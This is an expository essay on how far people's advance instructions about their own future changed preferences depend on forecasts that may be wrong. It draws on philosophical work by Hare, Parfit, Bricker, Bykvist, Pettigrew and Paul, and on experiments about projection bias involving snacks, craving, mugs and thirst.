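# Asking people what they want done if their preferences change: how far forecasting errors undermine the answers

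## What it means to have a wish about one's own changed preferences

A person can have wishes about her own future wishes, including what should happen if they change. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to order her groceries every week and leave out meat. The assistant sets up the order, then asks whether, if she requests chicken in the spring, it should just order the chicken or first remind her of what she said today.

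She can probably answer in a few seconds, but it is less obvious how much her answer is worth. She is speaking in January about a situation in which she will want something else, and nobody can yet ask her what she will think in April. Doctors and relatives depend on the same sort of answer when they follow a living will. Part of the difficulty is psychological, because people often misjudge how they will feel and what they will want, and small changes in the wording of a question can change their answers. But before asking how much those errors matter, we have to know what the answers are about, and it is easy to confuse two different things.

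Her *hypothetical preference* is what she would want if she were in that situation, with the preferences she would have there. In April, wanting chicken, she would presumably want the assistant to order it. Her *conditional preference* is what she wants now, in January, for that same situation. She may well want no chicken to arrive until she has had her reminder. Both preferences concern the same week in April, but she holds only the conditional one now.

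Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, uses this distinction in reconstructing an argument by the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare thought that if a person fully understands how badly she would want a pain to stop if she were in it, she already wants, now and just as strongly, that it should stop in that case. Philosophers call this conditional reflection. Hare denied that someone can completely understand a preference and still keep a critical distance from it. Daskal is unsure about this, so he is ambivalent about whether conditional reflection holds for preferences.

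If Hare is right, a woman who perfectly foresaw her April craving would already want the chicken ordered, and any other instruction from her would only be a sign that she had imagined April badly. One could then ask her to forecast what she will want in April instead of asking for an instruction.

Some cases seem to count against him. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, borrows one from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and he believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. His hypothetical preference for middle age is therefore a quiet and respectable life. Nagel allows him two responses. He may be so convinced that the later values are worthless that he gives them no claim on what he does now. Or he may treat both sets of values as tastes, adopt the principle that one should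 live in the style of one's choice, and make sure he can still choose a respectable life later. The two responses lead to opposite conditional preferences from the same forecast. Parfit adds that when values or ideals are at stake, rather than mere tastes, a rational person must give priority to the ones he now accepts. He says it would be clearly irrational to give equal weight to ideals the person now thinks contemptible.

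Hare could reply that the young man has not fully imagined being middle-aged. This is hard to refute, since a defender can blame every refusal on a failure of imagination, but it is also hard to believe that it is true of everyone who refuses. A woman who gave up meat because she thinks it wrong to kill animals may know exactly how good chicken will smell to her and still not want to eat it.

### Desires that lapse and desires that do not

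Whether the two preferences come apart depends largely on what kind of desire she has today. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, a paper on what it takes to do well by one's life as a whole, sorts desires with a pair of cases. (He credits the distinction to an unpublished manuscript of Parfit's.)

In the restaurant case, a diner about to order a huge meal wants dessert after it, not realising that by then he will be too full to want any. To determine whether he now prefers that the dessert come anyway, Bricker treats preferences as comparisons between whole possible worlds, each of which includes the diner's later desires as well as the food. The choice is then between a world where he gets dessert without wanting it and a world where he neither gets nor wants it. If his present desire is *conditional on its own persistence*, meaning that it counts only if he still has it later, he prefers, even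 now, the world without dessert. His preferences before and after the meal seemed to conflict, but they do not once the comparison is set out properly.

The other case concerns an author whose one lifelong passion has been to produce a masterpiece and win posthumous fame. He finishes the work and immediately falls mortally ill. His last act must be either to send the manuscript to a publisher or to leave it where nobody will ever find it. He now decides, neither whimsically nor in a frenzy, that he no longer cares about posthumous fame and would rather not publish. If all his earlier desires were conditional on his continuing to have them, they lapse, and none of them counts against his present wish. Bricker thinks it extremely unlikely that they were all conditional in this way. The man would have answered "definitely not!" if someone had asked him in his youth whether to leave the completion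 of his life's work to the decision of his altered later self.

| What the earlier self prefers | If he still wants it later | If he no longer wants it later |
|---|---|---|
| The diner, before the meal | dessert | no dessert |
| The author, in his youth | publication | publication |

The two men differ only in the right-hand column, and people usually leave that part of a desire unstated. The diner who says "I'd like dessert afterwards" and the young author who says "I want to be famous when I'm dead" both report a desire about the future, but neither mentions what should happen if the desire goes. Bricker fills in the column by imagining a question. Parfit does much the same with a man who has spent fifty years working to save Venice. The man asks himself whether he wants the city saved even if he later stops caring, and he answers yes.

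Parfit also offers something like a rule of thumb for guessing the answer. Many desires are for things we expect to satisfy us, or to distress us if we don't get them. Once such a desire has gone, fulfilling it gives no satisfaction and frustrating it causes no distress, so it naturally lapses. Someone who wants to swim when the Moon rises may want to only if she still feels like it then. This reason for lapsing doesn't apply to other desires. A traveller who hears a stranger's hopes on a train can strongly want the stranger to succeed while knowing that the feeling won't last the week. Parfit reports that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later wanted something else, because he knew that other careers might tempt him.

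Under this rule, the woman in the grocery example probably has a desire like the diner's if she avoids meat because it makes her sluggish, and the assistant may as well order the chicken. If she avoids it on principle, her desire looks more like the author's. An assistant told only "no meat" can't tell which kind of desire she has. She may not know either, and many people would give both reasons.

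Bricker imagines the question and supplies the young man's reply himself. The reply is persuasive because readers can easily picture an ambitious youth giving it. A real youth would have to picture the change for himself, and he might well picture an old man broken by illness or bullied by relatives, when in the story the man calmly changes his mind. If told the change was calm, he might hesitate. The reply, "definitely not!", also does not settle what the dying man should do. Bricker concludes only that the conflict is genuine and that the earlier desire must be weighed. He notes another conception of prudence, on which past desires count for nothing and the man should plainly leave the manuscript unpublished.

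### Asking for a forecast and asking for an instruction

The assistant could have asked the woman either of the following.

- A *prediction question*: "Do you think you will want to eat meat again by the spring?"
- An *instruction question*: "If you do want meat again in the spring, and you ask me for it, what should I do?"

Her answer to the prediction question will prove right or wrong, because by April she will either want meat or not. Her answer to the instruction question states a conditional preference, which no fact about April can make true or false. She can combine the two answers however she likes. "Almost certainly not, but if I do, just order it" makes sense, and so does "Probably, and that's why I want you to remind me". If she gives the first reply and then does want meat, her forecast was wrong, but her instruction stands because she gave it for exactly that case.

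She could take "What would you want me to do if you wanted meat again?" as a question about what she will say in April, which is to order it, or about what she says now about April. Two people with the same wishes could therefore give opposite replies, and an assistant that recorded both replies as instructions would misunderstand one of them.

The questions are separate, but an instruction can still depend on a prediction. If the woman says "remind me, because I'd feel terrible afterwards", her reason is an *affective forecast*, Wilson and Gilbert's (2005) term in *Affective Forecasting* for a prediction about one's emotional reactions to future events. She may also be subject to *projection bias*, the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, say that people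 generally predict correctly the direction in which their tastes will change but misjudge how far. She might expect some craving but base her instruction on a much milder one than she gets. A separate problem is the *framing effect*, in which describing the same options differently changes the stated preference, as might happen if she were asked "Should I let you break your resolution?" instead of "Should I respect your choice?" about the same delivery of chicken.

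### What would make such an answer a good one

An instruction cannot come true, so judging it requires standards other than accuracy. Three seem reasonable, but each is harder to apply than it looks.

The woman should give roughly the same answer if the assistant asks again next week in other words and nothing relevant has happened in between. If her answer changes with the phrasing, the assistant learns more about the effect of the phrasing than about her. She may also have no settled answer. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, points out that many people have never thought about how much their future selves should count when they decide on a pension contribution, and so have not yet given them any fixed weight. He notes that when people have no strong prior preferences, merely listing an option first can lead them to choose it. Someone in that position will still reply if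 asked, but she may make up her answer on the spot and give a different one next time.

The answer should also rest on a correct picture of the change, which includes more than how strong the craving will be. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that values can change gradually or abruptly, permanently or briefly, and through outside forces or from within. The woman may want chicken in April because a doctor has told her she is anaemic, because she has read a good argument and no longer thinks it wrong to eat birds, or because she is tired and has walked past a rotisserie. It would be odd if she wanted the same response to all of these. Parfit makes the related point that someone who can already see that a later view will be better justified has in effect adopted it now, while someone who expects the loss of her ideals to be a corruption has reason to side with her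 earlier self. His own loss of interest in poetry fit neither case, since he never decided that poetry mattered less. If an instruction question is worded only as "if you change your mind", the woman has to imagine the cause herself, and she may imagine one that never happens.

Finally, the answer should be one that she still stands by. The obvious check is to ask her afterwards. There is a similar test in the theory of nudges, which steer people's choices by how the options are presented, without removing any. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes the people it affects better off, "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Pettigrew takes up an objection that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later raised, which is that a choice can change the values by which the person then judges it.

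Pettigrew's example is someone who would rather stay child-free but who, after adopting, would love the child and be glad. She now values the child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, and after adopting she would value them at 4 and 128. A government that pushed her into adopting would pass the test, even though it had pushed her towards something she did not want by changing what she wants. Asking for approval both before and after does not fix the test. Pettigrew describes another person who values parenthood at 128 and the child-free life at 120. If she adopts, she will value parenthood at 12 and the child-free life at 8. She approves of adopting at both times, but she has exchanged a life she would have valued at 120 for one she values at 12.

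Pettigrew's remedy is to let the person weigh her present and future values together. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores 99 for the second person and staying child-free scores 120, so she should not adopt. For the first person, the same weights give 38 and 12, so she should. The first person's result shows how heavily the method depends on forecasts. On Pettigrew's figures, she should adopt as soon as she gives her future self more than a thirtieth of the weight, because that self is predicted to value parenthood at 128, far above the other values in her calculation. If the prediction had been 20, still more than double the value she gives parenthood now, the same three-to-one weights would have yielded 11, and she should have stayed child-free.

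Later approval has a further defect for instruction questions, because some instructions are meant to hold against the later wish. If someone had really asked the young author Bricker's question, and he had given the reply Bricker imagines, he would have been providing for the day when he came to disagree. His disagreement on that day could hardly be enough to show that the instruction was bad. Pettigrew distinguishes between whether a person is glad of the choice she made and whether she is glad that somebody nudged her into it. Similarly, in April the woman may be irritated by the reminder and want the chicken anyway, but still think she was entitled to ask for the reminder in January. Or she may think the January request was itself a mistake, because she had no idea then what the spring would be like. Only the second complaint counts against the instruction, and to hear it the assistant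 would have to ask her about the instruction as well as the chicken.

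## When a wrong forecast makes the answer wrong

Suppose the woman in the grocery example tells her assistant in January to refuse any order for chicken, because she expects to feel terrible after eating it. In April she eats some at a friend's house and feels fine. Her forecast was wrong, but whether her instruction was also wrong depends on why she gave it. If the forecast was her only reason, she no longer has a reason for the instruction. If she also thinks it's wrong to kill birds, she may leave it in place. Psychologists can measure how often people make mistakes like hers, but their results matter only for instructions that depend on a forecast, and we have to identify those mostly by argument.

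### Hare's principle

If Hare is right, every well-informed instruction depends on a forecast. Conditional reflection, a term from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, requires the present wish to match the fully known later one in sign (for or against) and in strength (Rabinowicz, 2009, *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*).

Hare's ethics relies on the claim that if you fully imagine being someone else, you acquire their preferences for the case in which you are in their position. In Rabinowicz's illustration, a teacher wants to cycle to the office, with strength 4, while two students waiting there want him to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. If he fully imagines being each student, he acquires preferences of strength 3 and 2 against his cycling, for the cases in which he is the one waiting. Hare wanted to add up the three preferences, get minus 1, and conclude that the teacher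 should drive. Rabinowicz, following earlier critics, argues that this doesn't follow, because the preferences concern three different situations and so don't oppose one another. Cycling today doesn't frustrate anything the teacher wants for situations he only imagines.

The gap is a problem for Hare, but not when the situations are a person's own possible futures. The woman can want no chicken in the spring if she hasn't changed, and want chicken if she has. But if the principle holds, her instruction for the second case reflects her forecast, including any errors in it. If she imagined a craving half as strong as the real one, her present wish for that case would be half as strong as it would be if she had full knowledge.

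Hare believed this because he thought that when we call someone in an imagined situation "I", we express a special concern for satisfying his preferences as well as describing him. On this view, a woman who thinks "that would be me, wanting the chicken" has already begun to favor satisfying the craving.

Rabinowicz is not convinced. If he had a sadistic disposition, he would wish to cause pain, but knowing this does not make him now want to cause pain in that case. It helps little to reply that he has not imagined this fully, since a more vivid picture of how much he would enjoy it might only make him keener for someone to stop him. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives a milder example. He wants to be honest and healthy in the future, and he wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy. He thinks it characteristic of personal ideals that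 they are not conditional on our continuing to hold them.

Rabinowicz suggests two repairs. The first restricts the principle to exclude later preferences that the person now judges corrupt or irrational. The sadist is then no longer a counterexample, but the woman's instruction depends on which changes she regards as corruption, and a forecast of her preferences doesn't include that judgment. The second repair treats the principle as a standard for ideally self-integrated and self-confident people instead of a truth about everyone. Then someone who knows what she will want can still want the opposite for that case, and an assistant that knows only her forecast can't infer what she actually wants.

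There may also be an argument from money. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that people who break the parallel principle for beliefs will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose, provided they give the imagined situation some chance of arising. Rabinowicz has suggested that something similar might hold for preferences. The argument wouldn't apply to Hare's own cases, since there is no chance that the teacher will turn out to be his student. But the woman may very well want chicken in April. She might pay £2 in January to lock the order and £3 in April to unlock it, which would leave her £5 poorer with the chicken she could have had anyway. That loss would give her as much reason to buy a better lock as to give up her January wish.

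So the principle is most believable for later preferences that the person does not object to, such as a change of taste, and in those cases a wrong forecast does make the answer wrong.

### Judging each life by the preferences held in it

Bricker asks which of a person's possible lives would be best for him when each life brings its own preferences. His example is a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is a teaching post in the Black Hills of Wyoming. If he turns it down, he will have to give up philosophy and drive a taxi in New York. He can't stand the thought of country living, and he would still feel that way as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer cattle to car horns and rodeos to symphonies, and he would be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a taxi driver.

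Bricker's rule is to judge each life by the preferences the person would hold in that life. Write U(v, w) for the value the person would place on life w if living life v, averaged over the whole of v. The best life is the one with the greatest U(w, w). Under this rule, what the taxi driver thinks of Wyoming does not count, and the philosopher should move.

| | His rating if he drives a taxi | His rating if he moves to Wyoming |
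|---|---|---|
| Life as a taxi driver | 40 | 20 |
| Life in Wyoming | 5 | 60 |

The rule compares 40 with 60. Now suppose that, once in Wyoming, he would really have rated his life there at only 35. He was right that the country would grow on him and that he would come to prefer it to the taxi, since 35 is more than 20. But he should have stayed in New York, where he would have rated his life at 40. So he needs to forecast the strength of the change as well as its direction, and he needs a decent forecast of life in the taxi.

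He also needs to know how fast the change would come. Bricker averages over the whole life, so a man who spends fifteen years missing the symphony will end up with a much lower figure than one who takes to rodeos in his first summer. (Bricker averages because a simple sum would reward mere length. Take a man who always rates a life of 51 years, the last of them a year of deterioration from cancer, at 100, and the same life without that year at 101. Summing over the years would favour the longer life by 5,100 to 5,050.)

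Bricker rejects an easier test of prudence, which asks whether a person prefers his own life to the alternatives, given the preferences he actually ends up with. His counterexample is a pill that makes a man the willing slave of a wicked master. The man's life is miserable, bad even by his own standards, but the pill also makes him prefer whatever happens to whatever might have happened. The easier test would count him as perfectly prudent because he would rank his own life above every other, while Bricker's rule counts him as the least prudent of all the people he could have been.

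Bricker's own rule has trouble with a different pill, the complacency pill, which leaves whoever takes it completely satisfied with life whatever happens. People who find the idea abhorrent beforehand would be delighted afterwards, so the rule seems to recommend the pill to them just as it recommends Wyoming. Bricker doubts that the contented person would still be him, because he thinks a sharp enough break in one's preferences is tantamount to death. He may be right, but it is not obvious why the break in Wyoming is mild enough to survive. The pill is also a problem for Hare. The example stipulates that whoever takes it will be satisfied, so anyone who would still say "don't let me take it" is not wrong about how satisfied she would be.

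Bricker's rule, then, applies to a person's instruction only so far as she is trying to make her own life go well. Bricker takes no view on whether it is rational to be prudent, and he defines the prudent act as the one that would in fact turn out best for the person, whether or not she could have known.

Bykvist defends a similar rule, and his version affects how prediction questions should be worded. He describes a person who would prefer life A to life B whichever she led. If she led A, she would rate A at 0 and B at minus 2. If she led B, she would rate A at 8 and B at 6. So she would be indifferent to her life in A but would like her life in B. Bykvist concludes that B is better for her, despite her preference for A, because what counts is how she feels about a life while leading it. A prediction question based on his rule should therefore ask how she would feel about each life while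 leading it, not which life she would prefer.

If he is right, "Which would you prefer, once you were there?" is a poor prediction question. This person could answer it correctly and still be led to choose the worse life. She would do better to predict how she would feel about the life she would actually have.

Bykvist had reached the same view earlier, in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, by considering someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. She can't decide by asking which choice her later self would endorse, because she will prefer whichever option she rejected. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees with the solution in its broadest form: if a choice will create one of two possible selves with opposed preferences, prudence favours the self who will experience more well-being. People who accept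 this can still hold very different views of what well-being is.

McKerlie has also suggested that regret should count separately. His example is someone satisfied with her career who deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to her best ideas. Bykvist answers that her attitude to her life as a whole should already include the regret. She would then have to forecast how she will feel about having that career together with everything it kept her from doing, not just whether she will like it. This seems much harder to get right than a forecast about chicken.

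### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks some of these forecasts are impossible, not just hard. People commonly decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that this method fails because nobody can know what having a child is like before having one. On her view, a woman who decides this way does not choose rationally, whether she becomes a parent or stays childless. Paul believes a version of the argument applies to adoption, and she extends it to many other life decisions.

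Krister Bykvist and H. Orri Stefánsson, replying in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), trace Paul's conclusion to her view that such experiences transform people in two ways. The transformation is epistemic when someone learns a thing she could have learned only by going through that kind of experience, and personal when her outlook and her most basic preferences change. They also note that the conclusion assumes what Paul sees as our culture's model of rational choice.

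Either sort of transformation can happen without the other. Someone who tastes a strange fruit learns what it tastes like and otherwise stays as she was. A recruit may know well in advance that police training will make her more conformist, and the result need not be mysterious. In a later paper, *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) finds an important grain of truth in Paul's argument, but only for a narrow set of cases. These include trying a new taste in a safe environment where no important objective values are at stake, but hardly parenthood.

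Other critics think we can know something beforehand about even the unfamiliar part. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences often resemble old ones enough to give us partial knowledge of them, from which we can assign reasonable probabilities to how desirable we would find them. A woman who has looked after her sister's baby for a fortnight has some idea of what it is like to be a mother, though she doesn't fully know. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) goes further, arguing that what an experience is like depends on facts about the experience and the person, and that the person can know these facts beforehand.

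These replies seem to show that a reasonable forecast is possible, but not that people usually make one. If the facts about the experience and the person are what matter, somebody else might know them better than she does. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) says that he has struggled for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child. He bases his thinking partly on having watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child above time with their friends. This gives him evidence about how people's values change when they become parents, and he didn't have to imagine parenthood to get it.

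Paul's argument is easy to misuse against advance instructions. If living in a care home really were impossible to imagine beforehand, someone who had only imagined it would have no basis for saying either "keep me at home, I would hate it there" or "move me, I'd be fine."

### How much of the answer hangs on the forecast

Pettigrew's own proposal is to average the values of a person's present and future selves, which makes the effect of a forecasting error easy to calculate. If the later self gets a share f of the weight, and the forecast of how much that self will value an option is off by e points, the option's score is off by f times e points. If the later self gets no weight, forecasting errors don't affect the score, but then her later values don't count at all.

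His example of Aneri shows how small the margin can be. She must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her now, while the conservation job suits her well. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and police work would fit her later values very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones. Suppose she now rates conservation at 10 and police work at 4, and expects to rate police work at 11 if she joins. If only the later self counts, which is close to Bricker's rule when the new values come quickly and last, she should join the police, by 11 to 10. If her forecast is two points too high, she will choose the wrong career. With equal weights, police work scores 7.5 against 10, and she should choose conservation unless she expects to rate police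 work above 16.

Even an accurate forecast can't settle how much weight she should give each of her selves. Pettigrew leaves open whether the self who decides should count for more than the others. He also allows past selves some weight, and she can remember their values instead of predicting them. In another of his examples, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has completely abandoned that desire. She now gets an offer to join a band and an offer to study physics on the same day. She doesn't have to forecast what her earlier self wanted, but she still has to decide whether that self's wishes should count. By April, the woman who gave the January instruction is a past self too. If past selves count for nothing, the assistant can ignore her instruction, however good her forecast was.

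### Which instructions need a forecast

One way to find out how far an instruction depends on a forecast is to ask whether the person would still give the instruction if the forecast were false and everything else stayed the same.

A woman who says "Keep me at home, I would hate a care home" gives only her forecast as a reason for staying. If she would settle in within a month and enjoy the company, her instruction is a mistake by Hare's principle and by Bricker's rule, and probably by her own standards too. Staying could also be a mistake if she would dislike the home, as she expects, but less than being alone in her house after a fall. However, she may have reasons she hasn't given. She may want to die in the house where she raised her children, for example, and could still want that after learning that she would like the home.

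"Never publish this, even if I beg you" may rest on a promise to the people the manuscript describes, in which case the instruction doesn't depend on how the writer will feel later. Fernando, in Pettigrew's example, is in a similar position. His pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and the decision is binding. He would like to opt in, although he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he opts in on principle, he has correctly forecast that his preference will change, but he might have underestimated how strongly he will feel. He might be willing to disappoint his children slightly but not to lie awake over it every night for twenty years, so even a principled instruction can depend on a forecast of how strong the later preference will be.

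Some wishes about the future sound like instructions but aren't. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (Moreno, 2025) describes someone who loves grapes and knows that she will dislike them when she is old. If she speaks favourably of having grapes in old age, she most likely means that she would enjoy them if she had them now. She doesn't care whether her older self gets any. Moreno calls this a merely counterfactual attitude and contrasts it with the attitude of a young person who already minds that her older self will own a certain ring.

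Moreno uses the contrast to criticise a later paper by Bykvist. Bykvist's 2007 rule compared whole lives and assumed, for simplicity, that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each one. The later paper applies the idea to periods within a single life, so that how well off a person is during a period depends only on her attitudes, at that time, towards that period. Moreno objects that if the young person really minds about the ring, it is arbitrary to leave this out of an account of how well she is doing while young. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests a useful check on an instruction, which is whether the speaker would keep it after hearing a correct forecast. "Put grapes on my tray when I'm eighty" is probably a report of today's tastes, and a correct forecast would make the speaker drop it. The person who minds about the ring could hear the same kind of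 forecast and still not want her older self to have the ring.

Pettigrew's Erik is much like the grape lover. If he pays an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. Perhaps he wants physical pleasure at both ages, and only its source changes. In that case he could leave an instruction that names the pleasure instead of the park, and nearer the time somebody else could forecast what his body will tolerate. Pettigrew doubts that this works in general. A person might prefer to be childless before adopting and prefer to be a parent afterwards, and it is hard to say what constant desire would explain both preferences.

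The remaining answer, "do whatever I then want", can also depend on a forecast. The woman who gives it doesn't have to guess whether she will want chicken or tofu in April, because the instruction covers both. But she may endorse it only because she expects her wishes to change mildly, a forecast she probably never noticed making. If we told her that she would want to take Bricker's complacency pill, or to sign her house over to a man she met last week, she might well take the instruction back. The less she expects to change, the safer the instruction will look to her.

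## Experiments and market data on projecting present wants into the future

Projection bias puts a person's forecast somewhere between what she wants now and what she will want later. Loewenstein and colleagues express this in a formula, which they call simple projection bias:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here u is utility, or how much something is worth to her at a given moment, and c is what economists call consumption, which can be any experience that affects her well-being, including living in a care home. Her tastes depend on her state, which is s′ now, while she makes the forecast, and s at the later time. The number α measures the bias, from 0 if she forecasts her later tastes correctly to 1 if she expects them to be exactly what they are today.

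Suppose a woman values care at home at 9 now and will value it at 4 after her preferences change. She values a place in a care home at 2 now and will value it at 7 after the change. Her forecast for care at home is (1 − α) × 4 + α × 9 = 4 + 5α, and her forecast for the care home is (1 − α) × 7 + α × 2 = 7 − 5α.

| α | Forecast value of care at home | Forecast value of the care home |
|---|---|---|
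| 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 |

Once α exceeds 0.3, she wrongly expects that she will still prefer care at home. At 0.4, she expects care at home to drop from 9 to 6 and the care home to rise from 2 to 5. She is right about both directions, but she underestimates the changes and so doesn't expect her preference to reverse.

The threshold depends on how strong her preference is at each time. She now prefers care at home by 7 points and will later prefer the care home by 3, so the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 7) = 0.3. If she were later going to prefer the care home by 7 points, the threshold would be 0.5. Projection bias is therefore most likely to reverse an answer when someone feels strongly now and will feel only mildly the other way later.

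An error about how happy she will be need not affect her choice. If she doesn't foresee an illness that will lower her happiness by 3 points under either option, she will be too optimistic about both but still rank them correctly. Loewenstein and colleagues make a similar point in a 2002 version of their paper, using the example of a student who takes up smoking and plans to quit when she graduates. She may badly underestimate the harm to her health and still quit on schedule, but she might not quit if she underestimates how much she will crave the next cigarette.

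### Snacks for next week

Hunger is a good test of the model because everybody has experience with it. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) reports an experiment with 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The researchers offered each employee a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The choices were an apple, a banana, a chocolate bar, crisps or a nut snack. Half of the employees chose just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, some knew the snack would come after lunch and others knew it would come late in the afternoon. A week later the researchers returned at the promised time and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the earlier choice.

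| State when choosing ahead | State when the snack arrived | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Took an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | about 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | about 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | about 70% |

(The percentages for the day itself follow from the rates at which people changed their minds.)

The employees did take their future state into account. Those who were hungry when they chose were far more likely to choose junk food for a hungry afternoon than for a time just after lunch. But their present hunger also affected their choices. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest using the people who were in the same state both times as a guide to what people want in each state. By that measure, hunger raises the share who want junk food by 52 points, from 26 to 78 per cent. Full employees choosing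 for a hungry afternoon allowed for 30 of those points, and hungry employees choosing for after lunch allowed for 36, so they fell short by 42 and 31 per cent respectively. These figures are based on shares of people, not strengths of preference, so they are only loosely comparable to α, but both are above the 0.3 at which the woman in the example goes wrong.

The last column of the table casts some doubt on this reading. Of the employees who were full both times, only 26 per cent ordered junk food, yet about 70 per cent took it when it was in front of them. They can't have misjudged their future hunger, since they were just as full when they ordered. Read and van Leeuwen think these employees knew what they would feel like eating and ordered fruit to stop themselves from eating junk food later. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

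This pattern can arise without any forecasting error if people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, a virtuous option gives 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, a tempting option gives 100 at once and 100 later, and anything that isn't immediate counts for half. On the day, the virtuous option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the tempting one 100 + 50 = 150. Beforehand, all the benefits are in the future and count for half, so the virtuous option is worth 112.5 and the tempting one 100. A person with these values could order the apple in advance while correctly predicting that she will want the chocolate on the day.

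An advance order for an apple might therefore have been a forecast ("I'll fancy an apple") or an instruction ("bring me the apple, whatever I fancy"). Hunger at the time of ordering could have affected either. A hungry employee might have overestimated how much she would want a Mars bar after next week's lunch, or she might have cared less about her diet while hungry and been more willing to let herself have one. Only the overestimate is projection bias, and the experiment can't separate the two.

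Even the choices on the day were not entirely independent of the advance orders. Many employees felt they ought to take what they had ordered, although the researchers told them they could have anything. Read and van Leeuwen suspect, from an unplanned analysis, that ordering fruit in advance makes a person slightly more likely to eat it.

### Craving, mugs and thirst

Much the same ambiguity affects a study of a stronger want. Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, describes how Badger and colleagues followed 13 people with a heroin addiction who were taking a substitute, buprenorphine, on a controlled schedule. Over eight weeks the patients made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Just after a dose, they valued the extra one at a median of $35. Just before a dose, when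 they were craving it, they valued it at $60. The extra dose would arrive in the same circumstances either way, so the $25 difference comes from how they felt when they chose. (Craving patients would give up $75 for an extra dose they could have at once, but part of the gap between $60 and $75 may be impatience.)

These patients presumably knew what it was like to wait for an overdue dose, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. However, a patient who has just had a dose may turn down an extra one because he is trying to use less and thinks he should go without even when he craves it. He could know exactly how bad Friday will be and still take $40 instead. With only 13 patients, the medians might also have been rather different in another group.

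Willpower is less of a problem in experiments with coffee mugs. People tend to ask more for an object they own than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Loewenstein and Adler showed 14 people at Carnegie Mellon University a mug and asked them to imagine they owned it and could sell it. On average, they expected to ask $3.73, but they asked $5.40 after receiving the mug. At the University of Pittsburgh, 22 people expected to ask $3.27 and then asked $4.56. Both forecasts were about 30 per cent too low, and it is hard to think of a principle that would lead people to want their later selves to undervalue a mug.

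Participants who received mugs without first making a forecast asked for even more, $6.46 at Carnegie Mellon and $4.98 at Pittsburgh. Perhaps the forecasters kept their asking prices down to stay close to their forecasts. If so, their forecasts were less accurate than the figures suggest, but the groups are too small to be sure.

The evidence on thirst is much weaker. Kramer and colleagues gave 33 adults salty pretzels and asked whether they would like pretzels or water the next day. Only 21 per cent chose pretzels, compared with 66 per cent of the 32 adults who answered the same question after a lecture without eating any. The pretzel eaters may have been too thirsty to imagine wanting anything except a drink, but the researchers questioned the two groups in different settings and did not assign people to them at random.

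In *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow*, Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) analysed the choices of 198 students, whom they had randomly assigned either to eat pretzels for five minutes or to sit quietly in the same laboratory. Of the students who ate pretzels, 20 per cent wanted pretzels the next day, compared with 21 per cent of those who sat quietly. The pretzel eaters chose much as those in the original experiment had, but so did the students who had eaten nothing salty. The researchers also repeated the lecture version with 63 people, and only 32 per cent chose pretzels, about half the original share.

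Mazachowsky and colleagues call this a partial replication. Their main remaining evidence for an effect of thirst is that, across the two groups, thirstier students were more likely to choose water for the next day. This evidence is weak because the students may have differed in other ways. One said they didn't often eat pretzels but always drank lots of water. Such a student could easily be thirsty today and want water tomorrow without projecting anything. The order of the options had a larger effect than the pretzels did. When the experimenter named water first, 86 per cent chose it, compared with 73.5 per cent when it was named second. However, almost four in five students wanted water even without the pretzels, which left little room for thirst to raise the figure. A snack that more people wanted would have made a better test.

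### Tiredness, or not knowing the job

People who have never been in a state may misjudge it because they lack information. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2024) try to separate this ignorance from projection. They paid people online to do a tedious task, counting how often a given symbol appeared in a grid of 150. Each count took about 75 seconds. After 5 counts, 298 workers predicted how many more they would be willing to do for $3 once they had finished 20. They predicted 22.1 on average, but after finishing 20 they were willing to do only 17.0, so they had overestimated their willingness by about 30 per cent. They could earn a bonus if their prediction was within 5 of their eventual answer. Ninety-three lost it by predicting too high and only 23 by predicting too low.

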